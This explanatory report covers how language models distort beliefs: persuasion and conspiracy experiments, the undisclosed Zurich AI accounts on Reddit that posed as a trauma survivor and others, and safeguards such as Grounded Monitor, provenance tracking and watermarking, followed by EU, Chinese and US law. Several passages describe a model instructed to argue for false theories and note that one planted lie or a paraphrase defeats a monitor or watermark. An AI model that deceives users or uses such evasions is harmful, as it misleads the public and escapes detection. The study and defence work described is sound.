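Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring false belief. In a 2024 study in *Science* by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to talk them out of it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker who examined 128 of the model's claims rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

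Costello and colleagues reported in 2026 on conversations between GPT-4o and people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. When instructed to argue for the theory, the model strengthened belief in it about as effectively as it weakened belief when arguing against it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly reduced this effect, and a later corrective conversation reversed it. The study is the most direct experimental evidence that a language model can give real people false beliefs.

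Most people who use an assistant want information, and nobody has told the assistant to argue with them. In a 2025 study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had 2,858 people research political issues with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search. Both groups became more likely to believe true statements and less likely to believe false ones, by about the same amount. This held even when the researchers told the chatbot to be persuasive or to flatter the user.

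This result counts against inferring from the audits' error rates that chatbots leave their users misinformed. A chatbot that is inaccurate one time in five could still leave its users better informed if they knew little to begin with. It could also leave them no worse off than a search engine would, since search results contain errors too. But an average gain across several issues can hide a loss on one of them. If search results or a chatbot's training are misleading about the town's water, users could learn a lot about immigration and climate policy and still be wrong about the water.

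### An experiment on people who had not agreed to it

All these participants knew they were taking part in research, and most knew or could guess that they might be talking to a machine. Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to find out what happens when people don't know. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Posters award a symbol called a delta to replies that change their view.

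The accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. In a draft paper, the researchers reported that their comments succeeded 9% to 18% of the time, depending on the method, compared with about 3% for human users. In one version, a second model guessed the poster's age, gender, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the reply. These replies were hardly more successful than those written without this information.

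The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, after the researchers told them about it. The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers hadn't asked its users for consent. Some accounts had posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The researchers replied that asking for consent would have made the experiment unrealistic, that they had read every comment before it was posted, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said the company would make legal demands. The researchers decided not to publish the study.

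The ethical failure also weakens the science, because the draft has never passed peer review and the false identities make its result hard to interpret. A poster may have changed her mind because of an argument or because she believed she was talking to a survivor. The researchers also didn't randomise the human comparison. They compared their accounts with everyone who happened to comment, including people who wrote one careless line or arrived after the poster had stopped reading. A delta is also a public gesture on a forum whose members have asked for their views to be challenged. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI accounts could take part in a human forum for months without detection, but much weaker evidence of how far they changed beliefs.

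### Does the change last and spread?

Persuaded people may drift back to their earlier opinions. In the 2025 *Science* experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after one month. For their later study, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. The shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift produced by human persuaders from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

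The same pattern appeared in behaviour in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus, and AI by 21.3% of the bonus. When participants had another chance to donate four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect.

These figures imply that, if every conversation had the average effect, a campaign would need to hold conversations with roughly 8% of the population just before the measurement to move the population's average opinion by one point. If the conversations had taken place ten months earlier, the campaign would have needed to reach more than half the population. Participants in the study were paid, and the median conversation lasted about 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues say that such conditions would be hard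 to reproduce outside a survey.

For people who use an assistant every day, a new conversation can renew the effect before the last one has faded, but nobody has measured this. It is also unclear from the follow-ups why the effect lasts so much longer on some topics than on others. The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted for two months without shrinking, while the shift in policy opinions shrank by more than half in one month. Perhaps people remember a specific flaw they have learned of in a theory, whereas everyday news and conversation soon push an opinion about tax back to where it was.

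There is hardly any direct evidence on whether people pass on what a model has told them. None of the persuasion experiments described here followed participants' friends or relatives. The simulations include this step, but only with agents, not people.

### Elections, shared opinions and trust

No published study has traced a false claim from a model's answer, through the people who read and believed it, to a lasting change in what a population believes, and there is no accepted method for doing so. Pierri (2025), in *The Role of AI Agents for Online Information Disorders*, notes a lack of reliable methods for evaluating how AI-generated misinformation campaigns affect society. The existing evidence is indirect and covers only a few outcomes that such distortion might affect.

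Elections have attracted the most attention. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, identified 27 viral AI-generated fakes during the UK, French and European Parliament elections of 2024 and found no evidence that these had changed the results. That is reassuring about fakes, but a search for viral images and videos would miss wrong answers in private conversations with chatbots. Election results also depend on the economy, the candidates and much else, so only a large effect would be visible in them. In the US midterms of 2026, only a small share of people used chatbots for election information, which limits the effect chatbots could have had, but that share doesn't cover people who read AI summaries in their search results.

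Pierri's own work on vaccines shows what a population study might look like. His team matched tweets containing vaccine misinformation to US regions and compared them with daily surveys about vaccination. Regions with more misinformation had more hesitancy and lower uptake, even after the team allowed for politics, demographics and income. The study predates chatbots, and the association could arise because hesitant people share more misinformation. But the team measured exposure and belief in the same places, which no comparable study of language models has done.

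Some experimental evidence suggests that models could make opinions more alike. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side, and in a survey afterwards their opinions had moved the same way. If millions of people used one assistant with one leaning, their opinions might converge. No one has yet measured well whether this has happened, and Qiu and colleagues' data on ChatGPT users don't settle it.

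People's beliefs could also be distorted if they trust good sources too little. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that trust in news has fallen to 37%, its lowest level since 2015, while the use of chatbots for news has grown. The two trends may be unrelated. According to the EBU, 42% of UK adults say they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors, but people don't always predict their own reactions accurately.

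In a field experiment, Filipe Campante and colleagues showed some readers of the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers then reported slightly lower trust in news, including in the newspaper itself. Yet they visited its website about 2.5% more often in the following days and were a little more likely to still be subscribers five months later. People may value a source they consider dependable more when good information becomes harder to recognise.

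### The case for doubting a large effect

Several researchers think the danger has been greatly exaggerated. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case for this view in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in October 2023. They addressed fears that generative AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better targeted.

On quantity, they argued that adding more misinformation changes little if nobody wants more of it. There was already far more online than anyone could read, and the people who consume it tend to look for it because it suits their politics or their distrust of institutions. On quality, they pointed out that crude methods, such as putting a new caption on an old photograph, already work well enough, and that reliable publishers can use the same AI tools to improve their own work. On targeting, they argued that political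 messages generally have small effects and that tailoring them adds little.

Ceren Budak and colleagues reviewed behavioural data on social media in *Nature* in 2024 and found that most people see little false or inflammatory content, while a small fringe with strong motives to seek it out sees a great deal. Large totals, such as the number of times users viewed Russian posts, can therefore be misleading. They didn't conclude that misinformation is harmless, and they wanted researchers and platforms to concentrate on the heavily exposed fringe and on countries outside North America and Western Europe, about which much less is known.

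Other evidence supports this. In 2020, Jennifer Allen and colleagues estimated that fake news made up 0.15% of Americans' daily media consumption. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on US campaigns. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in general elections. Schroeder and colleagues, who warn about AI swarms, accept that field experiments have found at most modest shifts in attitude.

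Some of this reasoning is dated, because Simon and his co-authors wrote in 2023, before Google placed AI summaries at the top of ordinary searches and before X users could call Grok into a thread. They were concerned with false content that somebody makes and then has to distribute. The argument from demand works well against that threat, and it still gives a reason to doubt that easily produced text alone will win an influence operation a large audience. It works less well for wrong answers to sincere questions. The resident who asked about her tap water received a false claim because she wanted to know whether she could drink it, not because she wanted false content.

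The finding that exposure to unreliable sites is concentrated may not transfer to AI answers. Budak and colleagues could identify people who visit such sites, but errors in an assistant's answers can reach anyone who uses it, including people who avoid those sites. Only usage records could show whether the errors are spread widely or fall mostly on certain topics and languages.

The belief that persuasion is always weak also needs revising. It was based mostly on advertisements, leaflets and brief contacts, and conversations with current models have much larger immediate effects. But the sceptics were right to doubt targeting, since personal information added little to persuasion in the *Science* experiments or on Reddit. There is also good evidence for their view that the effects fade, as most of the effect on policy opinions had gone after ten months.

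Attention also remains scarce. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that messages tend to vary far more in how many people they reach than in how persuasive they are, so a very persuasive model with a small audience may have less effect than a mildly persuasive one that everybody consults. This suggests monitoring widely used assistants more closely than covert networks of accounts. Those assistants are not instructed to deceive anyone, and in the one large trial that compared them with search, they left people about equally well informed.

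## What can be checked or changed besides the model?

Someone could catch the false claim about the town's water at four points: when the assistant draws its conclusion, when agents pass the claim to one another, when the forum and the search engine spread it, and when a resident reads it. Researchers have proposed safeguards at each point but have tested them unevenly, and more often on models than on people.

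### Checking a conclusion against its evidence

A feed of true posts that points to a false conclusion will pass any check of its individual statements. Hu and colleagues, who built such feeds, therefore designed Grounded Monitor to check the step from the posts to the conclusion. It works as follows:

1. A language model compares each post with the claim and labels it. A post "grounds" the claim if the claim must be true whenever the post is accurate. An "abductive" post makes the claim more plausible without establishing it. The other two labels are "undermines" and "irrelevant".
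2. The monitor sets the abductive posts aside and checks whether any grounding post remains.
3. It calculates how strongly the feed promotes the claim. This score, called salience, is (*n*<sub>g</sub> + *n*<sub>a</sub> − *n*<sub>u</sub>) divided by half the number of posts, rounded up, and limited to between 0 and 1. The three counts are of grounding, abductive and undermining posts.
4. If salience is at least 0.5 and no post grounds the claim, the monitor adds a warning to the assistant's instructions.

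In the town example, the posts about the smell, the closed school and the council van are all abductive. Three divided by two is 1.5, so salience is capped at 1 and the monitor warns the assistant. If the utility had posted that its tests found contamination, that post would ground the claim and the monitor would give no warning. The assistant sees every post in either case.

Four small open-weight models judged 158 rumours and 80 true claims with and without the monitor. The researchers had built the feeds for rumours and true claims in the same way, to promote the claim. They counted a decision as correct if the model accepted a true claim or did not accept a rumour. The monitor raised accuracy by 11.2 to 29.0 percentage points on feeds with the original names, and by 5.6 to 13.7 points on new feeds with fictional names.

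Some of this gain may come from general caution. The researchers gave the models an "uncertain" option at the same time as the monitor, and the warning told them to choose it over "true" if a claim had only abductive support. "Uncertain" counted as correct for rumours, which made up two-thirds of the claims, so a model that never accepted any claim would have scored 66.4%. With the monitor and fictional names, the four models scored between 68.3% and 76.8%, only 2 to 10 points better. Each scored lower with the original names.

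The monitor also often fails to recognise true claims. It found a grounding post in only 38.8% of the feeds for true claims. Because these feeds promoted their claims about as strongly as the rumour feeds did, the monitor probably warned against around 60% of the true claims. The paper reports a combined score for rumours and true claims, with no separate results for the true ones. A score of about 72% could come from a model that rejected 90% of rumours but accepted only 36% of true claims, or from one that rejected 70% and accepted 76%. To isolate the monitor's contribution, researchers could offer the "uncertain" option without the warning, and give the same warning on randomly chosen feeds.

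The monitor misses true claims partly because it judges each post separately. Two altitude readings can together establish that a plane descended quickly, though neither can alone. Hu and colleagues suggest extending the monitor to link each premise to its source and check the reasoning between them. Even the simple version needs one model call per post, and someone has to specify the claim in advance. On a live service, software would first have to work out which claim a feed promotes.

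The monitor also does not check whether the posts are accurate. Once a resident has pasted the assistant's answer into the forum, one post states outright that the water is contaminated. The monitor counts that post as grounding the claim, so the warning disappears. A single lie or repeated error can therefore defeat the monitor unless other software tracks where posts came from.

### Recognising a shared source

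*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) sets two requirements for a model that knows the origin of each report. A report that only relays existing evidence should leave the model's estimate unchanged. A new observation should change the estimate by the same amount no matter how many relayed reports came before it.

In the brown-water example, three copies of the first post should leave the probability of contamination at 23%, and a report from a second witness should then raise it to 47%. A reader who counted all five posts as independent would reach 96%.

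The paper supplies the model with the full history of synthetic reports and treats finding that history as a separate problem. On a public forum, finding it is likely to be the harder part. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after attacks in which one actor poses as many, cites work by Lee and Kim in which differently worded passages created false corroboration and got past filters for near-duplicates. It also points out that schemes that reward agents when their reports agree can reward copying, since two reports may agree because one agent copied the other rather than because both observed the same thing.

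Knowing that reports share a source may not be enough to prevent a model from giving them too much weight. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) cites *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, a study of models that give too much credit to several pieces of medical evidence from one trial.

People can also forge a written label. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), models weigh a message differently depending on its claimed source, even when nothing authenticates the claim, so anyone who can edit the text can give it extra weight. Someone who copied the brown-water post four times could add "I saw this myself" to each copy. A reliable record must be something posters can't write themselves, such as one the forum's software creates and signs.

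### Recording why an agent changed its answer

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents keep a record of every claim they rely on. Each entry would list the claim's strength, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of its source and a score for vulnerability to manipulation. If the utility later refuted the contamination claim, an operator could find every conclusion that depended on it. A "Cognitive Firewall" would block large belief changes that exploit a vulnerability and lack enough evidence.

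The design also limits the influence of agreement. An agent's new belief is

its own update + γ × λ × (pull towards the group's view),

where λ is the strength of social influence and γ is a gate between 0 and 1. The gate closes as sources become less independent, evidence weaker, or signs of coordination stronger, and when all the agreement comes from one cluster of the network. If the gate worked perfectly, four copies of one post would have no more influence than the original. The equation leaves open how to measure these four things and combine them.

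Li and colleagues tested a prototype on two other problems. In 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, it reduced the share of responses that another model judged unsafe from 67.92% to 8.19%, and it wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 cases from a test of attacks on agents, the unprotected agent chose the attacker's tool 26 times (6.5%), and the prototype stopped all 26 choices. With so few cases, the prototype could still miss about one in ten such attacks. Neither test involved rumours or manufactured agreement. Several of the researchers also worked on Grounded Monitor, and no independent team appears to have tested either design.

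Such records put privacy at risk. If the system kept them about users as well as agents, the vulnerability scores would help anyone who wanted to manipulate those users. Li and colleagues themselves discuss this threat to "mental privacy".

The gate could also suppress a true minority report. Suppose an old shared pipe turns the water brown in the homes on only one street. The neighbours know one another and all post on the same evening. Their agreement comes from a single cluster and looks coordinated, so the gate would discount the only first-hand evidence.

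### Finding coordinated accounts or limiting their reach

He et al. propose that platforms look for three signals of synthetic consensus: accounts that post at the same time or reply after unusually regular delays, unusual clusters in who passes information to whom, and shifts in opinion that ordinary discussion would not produce. They have not tested such a detector. Opinions in their simulation settled within a few rounds, so a platform would have to notice the signals almost immediately.

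Wei and colleagues matched published attacks with published defences and found no defence aimed directly at long campaigns by coordinated bots or at false stories that develop over several rounds of comments. They also warn that detectors rely on data about account behaviour, which raises concerns about privacy and fairness. Platforms, they add, need to distinguish manipulation from legitimate collective action. Members of a residents' group campaigning for a new water main, for example, may also post in unison.

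Even an accurate detector can flag more innocent accounts than coordinated ones if coordinated accounts are rare. Suppose 100 of a platform's 10,000 accounts are coordinated, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It flags 90 coordinated accounts and 198 innocent ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged accounts are innocent.

Limits on reach don't require the platform to identify anyone. In He and colleagues' simulated group of 50, the effect of a single added agent fell from 32.5 points to 13 when only half the group saw its posts. Limiting how often accounts post also helped. Eighty agents that posted once every eight rounds hardly affected a population of 200. These results come only from simulated people. A limit on everyone would also slow a resident who had found a real leak and kept posting about it.

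Operators of search systems can limit the influence of a single page. In one approach that Wei and colleagues describe, the model reads each retrieved passage separately before the results are combined, so a planted page can't affect how it reads the others. This should work when most pages are sound, but it offers little protection in a data void, where the planted pages may be the only ones.

### Marking content and proving personhood

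Content Credentials, a standard developed by an industry coalition called C2PA, attach a signed record to a photograph or video. The record can show which device or program created the file and how people have edited it since. It could expose a fake photograph of a council van, but the photograph in the town was genuine, and the assistant drew the wrong conclusion from it. A screenshot also doesn't carry over the record, and a record that names the photographer can endanger someone who needs to stay anonymous.

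A text watermark slightly alters a model's choice of words in a pattern that software can detect later. If assistants watermarked their answers, an agent reading the forum could tell that the post claiming contamination came from a model rather than a witness. Developers could also filter such text out of training data, which would weaken the feedback loop. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Google DeepMind researchers compared watermarked and ordinary text in a live trial of nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings.

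Paraphrasing makes machine-written text much harder to detect. Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues showed in 2023 that a paraphrasing program could evade several detectors, including one that looks for watermarks. It cut another detector's success rate from 70% to 5%. They proposed that companies store everything their models write and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. This method caught between 80% and 97% of paraphrased passages while wrongly flagging 1% of human writing. But the stored text would include answers to private medical questions. People can also run open-weight models without any watermark or stored copy.

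Proof of personhood can limit how many accounts one operator controls. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues describe a system in which an issuer checks that someone is a real person and gives them a single credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing their name. A site that allowed one account per credential would make it much harder to pass off a thousand accounts as a thousand people. Under that rule, Moltbook's 1.5 million registered accounts would have shrunk to roughly 17,000, one for each person who controlled them.

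However, a credential can't show who wrote a post, since a person can paste in a model's text or rent out their account. Requiring one may also exclude people who lack the necessary documents or distrust the issuer. Users' anonymity depends on a design that stops issuers and websites from linking their records.

### Community Notes with AI writers

The algorithm behind X's Community Notes publishes a user's note on a post only if people who usually disagree with one another rate the note helpful. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) cites studies in which notes reduced engagement with misleading posts and slowed their spread.

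*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting both people and language models write notes, but having only people rate them. X has since opened the system to AI note writers. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which Grok drafts a note and contributors rate it and suggest changes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), an account by the system's designers, cites an Indicator article headlined "8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes".

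*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) compared notes by one AI writer with notes by people on the live platform.

| Outcome | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rated helpful | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rated not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |
| Median time for helpful notes to reach that status | 7.38 hours | 5.90 hours |

The AI's notes were less likely than human notes to succeed, but also less likely to be clearly rejected. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI because it submitted notes later and so collected fewer ratings, which the algorithm penalises. Although the AI's success rate was below the human average, which a minority of successful writers raises, it was higher than that of 84.7% of individual human writers. The system's designers give a more favourable account, reporting that AI writers have made the system faster and increased the number of helpful notes.

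People who rate Community Notes can catch errors that AI writers share, but only if they consult other sources. X users also ask Grok to check claims, so a user could get the same mistake from Grok's answer and from a note that Grok drafted. More notes mean more work for the raters. Even before AI writers joined, a correct note could fail because one side refused to rate it helpful. A true account that only a minority accepts is at a disadvantage in any system that requires agreement across groups. The notes also appear only on public posts, so they can't correct what an assistant tells someone in private.

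### Showing readers sources and warnings

Hu and colleagues suggest that an assistant show which parts of an answer come directly from its sources and which depend on its own interpretation. The resident would then see that three posts reported a smell, a closure and a van, and that the assistant had added the connection to contamination. Unlike a list of links, this information would reach readers who never open a source. Hu and colleagues have not tested the proposal on people.

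Telling people that statements share a source may help less than calculations suggest. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* cites psychological research in which one speaker's repeated statements seemed to listeners like the opinion of many people, even when the listeners knew that the statements had the same source.

Warnings on individual claims have better support. Cameron Martel and David Rand combined 21 experiments with 14,133 participants in a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% on average, and by 12.9% among the people who trusted fact-checkers least.

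Labels can also mislead. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues reported in 2020 that when some false headlines carried warnings, people found the false headlines without warnings more believable. In a 2024 experiment by Matthew DeVerna and colleagues, ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts didn't significantly help people tell true headlines from false ones. They lowered belief in true headlines that the model had wrongly called false, and raised belief in false headlines that it was unsure about. Grounded Monitor makes models answer "uncertain" more often. That answer may be safe when another agent reads it, but it could make a rumour more credible to a person.

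### Testing a safeguard as part of a system

Wei and colleagues recommend testing every defence both under attack and in ordinary use, because a defence can look effective just by rejecting a lot. They also recommend measuring separately whether a planted page reaches the search results and whether it changes the answer. Attackers in the tests should have realistic budgets and limited knowledge of the system. They should also have to balance exposure against the risk of detection, since coordinated posting increases exposure but makes a campaign easier to spot.

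The result of a safeguard test also depends on which false claim it uses. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models adopt an error more often when it matches a wrong answer they already treat as plausible. A test that uses arbitrary falsehoods can therefore make a safeguard look better than it is. For the town, the right test uses a rumour of contamination, because the model already associates contamination with smells and closed schools.

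Tests also need to include true alarms, in realistic proportions. Suppose an assistant receives 100 claims of contamination, ten of them true. A monitor that warned against 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones, close to the likely rates for Grounded Monitor, would warn against 81 false claims and 6 true ones. If the assistant rejected all of these, the town would avoid more than 13 false alarms for each real one it missed, but this would do more harm than good if people kept drinking contaminated water. The assistant could instead send the doubtful claims to someone at the utility, as Hu and colleagues suggest. This step need not miss any real alarms, but that person would have to check 87 of the 100 claims.

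## Who should be responsible, and what does the law require?

If someone at the utility checks doubtful claims about the water, someone has to pay for that work and be responsible for the mistakes the checker misses, though not necessarily the same person. Courts and regulators usually ask who caused a harm, who could have foreseen it and who could have prevented it at reasonable cost, and in the town the answers are different people.

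### Many hands

Everyone involved knew something that the others didn't.

| Party | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Residents who posted | What they had seen or smelled | Very little, since each post was true |
| Operators of the forum and the search system | When posts appeared and what the ranking left out | Mark copies, add the school's notice |
| The model's developer | How often the model jumps to conclusions in tests, but nothing about the town | Train it to stay closer to its evidence |
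| The assistant's operator | The question, the retrieved posts and how many people got the answer | Search again, separate inference from report, correct the answer later |
| The reader | Her question and the full answer | Ring the utility, or post the whole answer |
| The utility | That it had raised the chlorine dose | Announce it |

Changing almost any one of these contributions might have prevented the error, so asking who caused it doesn't single anyone out. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands.

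The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For this rumour, that was probably the utility, which only had to post a notice. But the utility can't prevent similar mistakes about schools or hospitals in other towns. The assistant's operator handles all of those questions, and only the operator can count how many people received the same wrong answer. The operator may therefore be the party that can prevent this whole class of errors most cheaply.

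When two parties share the fault, there is no single correct way to divide it. In the brown-water example, the careless assistant left readers 66 points too confident that the water was contaminated. Improving the assistant alone removed 32 of those points, marking the copies alone removed none, and doing both removed all 66. The forum's operator could truthfully say that marking copies would have made no difference with that assistant, and the assistant's developer could say that a better model would have fixed less than half of the problem. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each party's contribution over the two orders in which they could make their fixes. It assigns 49 points to the assistant and 17 to the forum, but a court could reasonably choose another rule.

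Responsibility can also change over time. The operator may have had no reason to expect the first wrong answer. But once the utility has explained the smell, only the operator could find the people who received that answer and correct it.

### When nobody has posted a falsehood

All three posts were true, so a duty to remove false posts would have achieved nothing before the assistant answered. It also would not cover true but misleading news stories. Research that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found that these stories increased vaccine hesitancy far more than false ones did.

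Liability law offers the resident little help, even though the assistant's answer was false. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a radio host, Mark Walters, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist had not believed it, and ChatGPT had warned that it could make mistakes. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that bad advice in a newspaper column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it still excludes information as such. Courts will have to decide whether that exclusion applies to an assistant's answer.

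Under EU consumer law, a trader's claim can be misleading because of its overall presentation, even if every fact in it is correct. This rule works because the trader chooses what to present and has a duty to the customer. Residents who post about a smell have no such role, and it would be unreasonable to hold each of them responsible for what a stranger's software might infer. A duty makes more sense for whoever selects and combines the posts.

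### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, imposes a duty of this kind on the largest services. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services and "related systems". These risks include harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections and public health. Companies must assess them every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and must then take measures to reduce them.

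PPC Land's *Systemic risk* distinguishes a single illegal post, which is a matter for moderators, from a recommender system, an advertising auction and a page design that together spread such posts widely, which are a systemic risk. A company can therefore breach the DSA even if no single post caused the breach.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to its press release, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold for designation. ChatGPT is the first chatbot with this status, but the Commission had already designated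 Google Search and Bing in 2023, and both now show AI-written answers. The Commission based its decision on what ChatGPT does rather than what OpenAI calls it. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, providers of other assistants that search the web are therefore likely to study the decision closely.

It is less clear whether the duties cover an answer that ChatGPT gives without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a related system. If it doesn't, a false claim from retrieved pages would fall within the designated service, but one from the model's parameters might not.

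The DSA also comes closer than most laws to covering interactions between services, but each company assesses only its own service. The Commission designated Reddit on the same day as ChatGPT, and OpenAI has had an agreement to use Reddit's content since 2024. If a false claim moved from ChatGPT to Reddit and back, each company would examine only what happened on its own service. The town's forum is far too small to have any of these duties.

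Companies also have considerable freedom to decide what they assess. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that X's three annual risk reports never assessed Grok, although X had built it into the platform. In late 2025 and early 2026, users used Grok to produce at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms, such as disinformation, if they can't enforce the DSA against content that is so clearly illegal.

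Outside audits are meant to catch such omissions. But *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) found that many auditors had declined to judge the areas that regulators were already investigating, because they lacked the regulators' information. Several companies had also changed how they score risks, so readers can't easily compare one year with the next. Two civil-society groups, Liberties and EPD, had earlier complained that the reports contained very little data on whether the companies' measures worked.

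The Commission has begun to challenge system design directly. In November 2026 it issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's recommendations draw users into "rabbit holes" of harmful videos. It was the first such finding to focus on a recommender system, according to Mitk.am's *ԵՄ-ն մեղադրում է TikTok-ին «ճագարի անցքեր» ստեղծող ալգորիթմ մշակելու մեջ* (2026), an Armenian news report. TikTok disputes the finding and can still respond. Asked about radicalisation, an official said the investigation had concentrated on mental health because the evidence there was strongest. A case about distorted beliefs would also be harder to make, because there is less evidence to draw on.

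### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

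The AI Act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", while the DSA ties it to a service. The AI Act's definition is a poor fit for harm that arises from how ordinary components are connected. The model that read four copied posts, for example, could have been an ordinary one.

Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. It lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model poses this risk if it makes it possible to strategically distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, for instance through deception or personalised persuasion. That would cover an influence operation but not the town's rumour, since nobody had a strategy. Signatories must also look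 for other systemic risks, and a developer could include unintended distortion among them, but the Code doesn't require every signatory to assess it.

The AI Act's transparency rules, in Article 50, apply to individual answers and files. Providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form software can read. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The rules don't apply to private individuals, so the resident can paste the assistant's answer into the forum without a label.

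Most of Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law from July, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave some providers longer. The machine-readable marking requirement applies from 2 August 2026 to systems new to the market from that day, and from 2 December 2026 to older ones, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the delay doesn't extend to the other transparency duties. The Commission has published guidelines to help providers comply, and there is a voluntary code on marking, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

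The Omnibus also connects the two laws. When an AI system is part of a very large platform or search engine, regulators are to look first at the company's DSA risk assessment, mitigation measures and audits. But they need the company's consent to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other. An official who learned from a model evaluation that an assistant often makes unsupported inferences might therefore be unable to use that finding in a DSA case about the same assistant.

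### China and the United States

China's labelling measures took effect in September 2025. Providers must add visible labels to AI-generated content and hidden ones to its files. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and tell readers whether content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. Article 50 by itself doesn't require platforms to track content from one service to another in this way. On a Chinese forum, the pasted answer about the water might carry a warning. But copying text leaves the file's hidden label behind, so the platform would need some other sign of where the text came from. The warning would also show only that a machine wrote the claim.

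The United States has no equivalent of the DSA's duties on systemic risk, and its federal agencies mostly regulate particular practices. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in phone calls cover AI-generated voices. The same year, a Federal Trade Commission rule banned fake consumer reviews, including those written by AI, and the sale of fake followers for commercial purposes.

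California has gone further. A 2018 law, in force since July 2019, bans using undisclosed bots to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. But it defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The state's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in generated images, audio and video, but not in text. From January 2027, large platforms will also have to show users any data they find in a file about its origin.

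| Measure | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| DSA risk duties | One large service and its related systems |
| AI Act duties for general-purpose models, and SB 53 | Single models |
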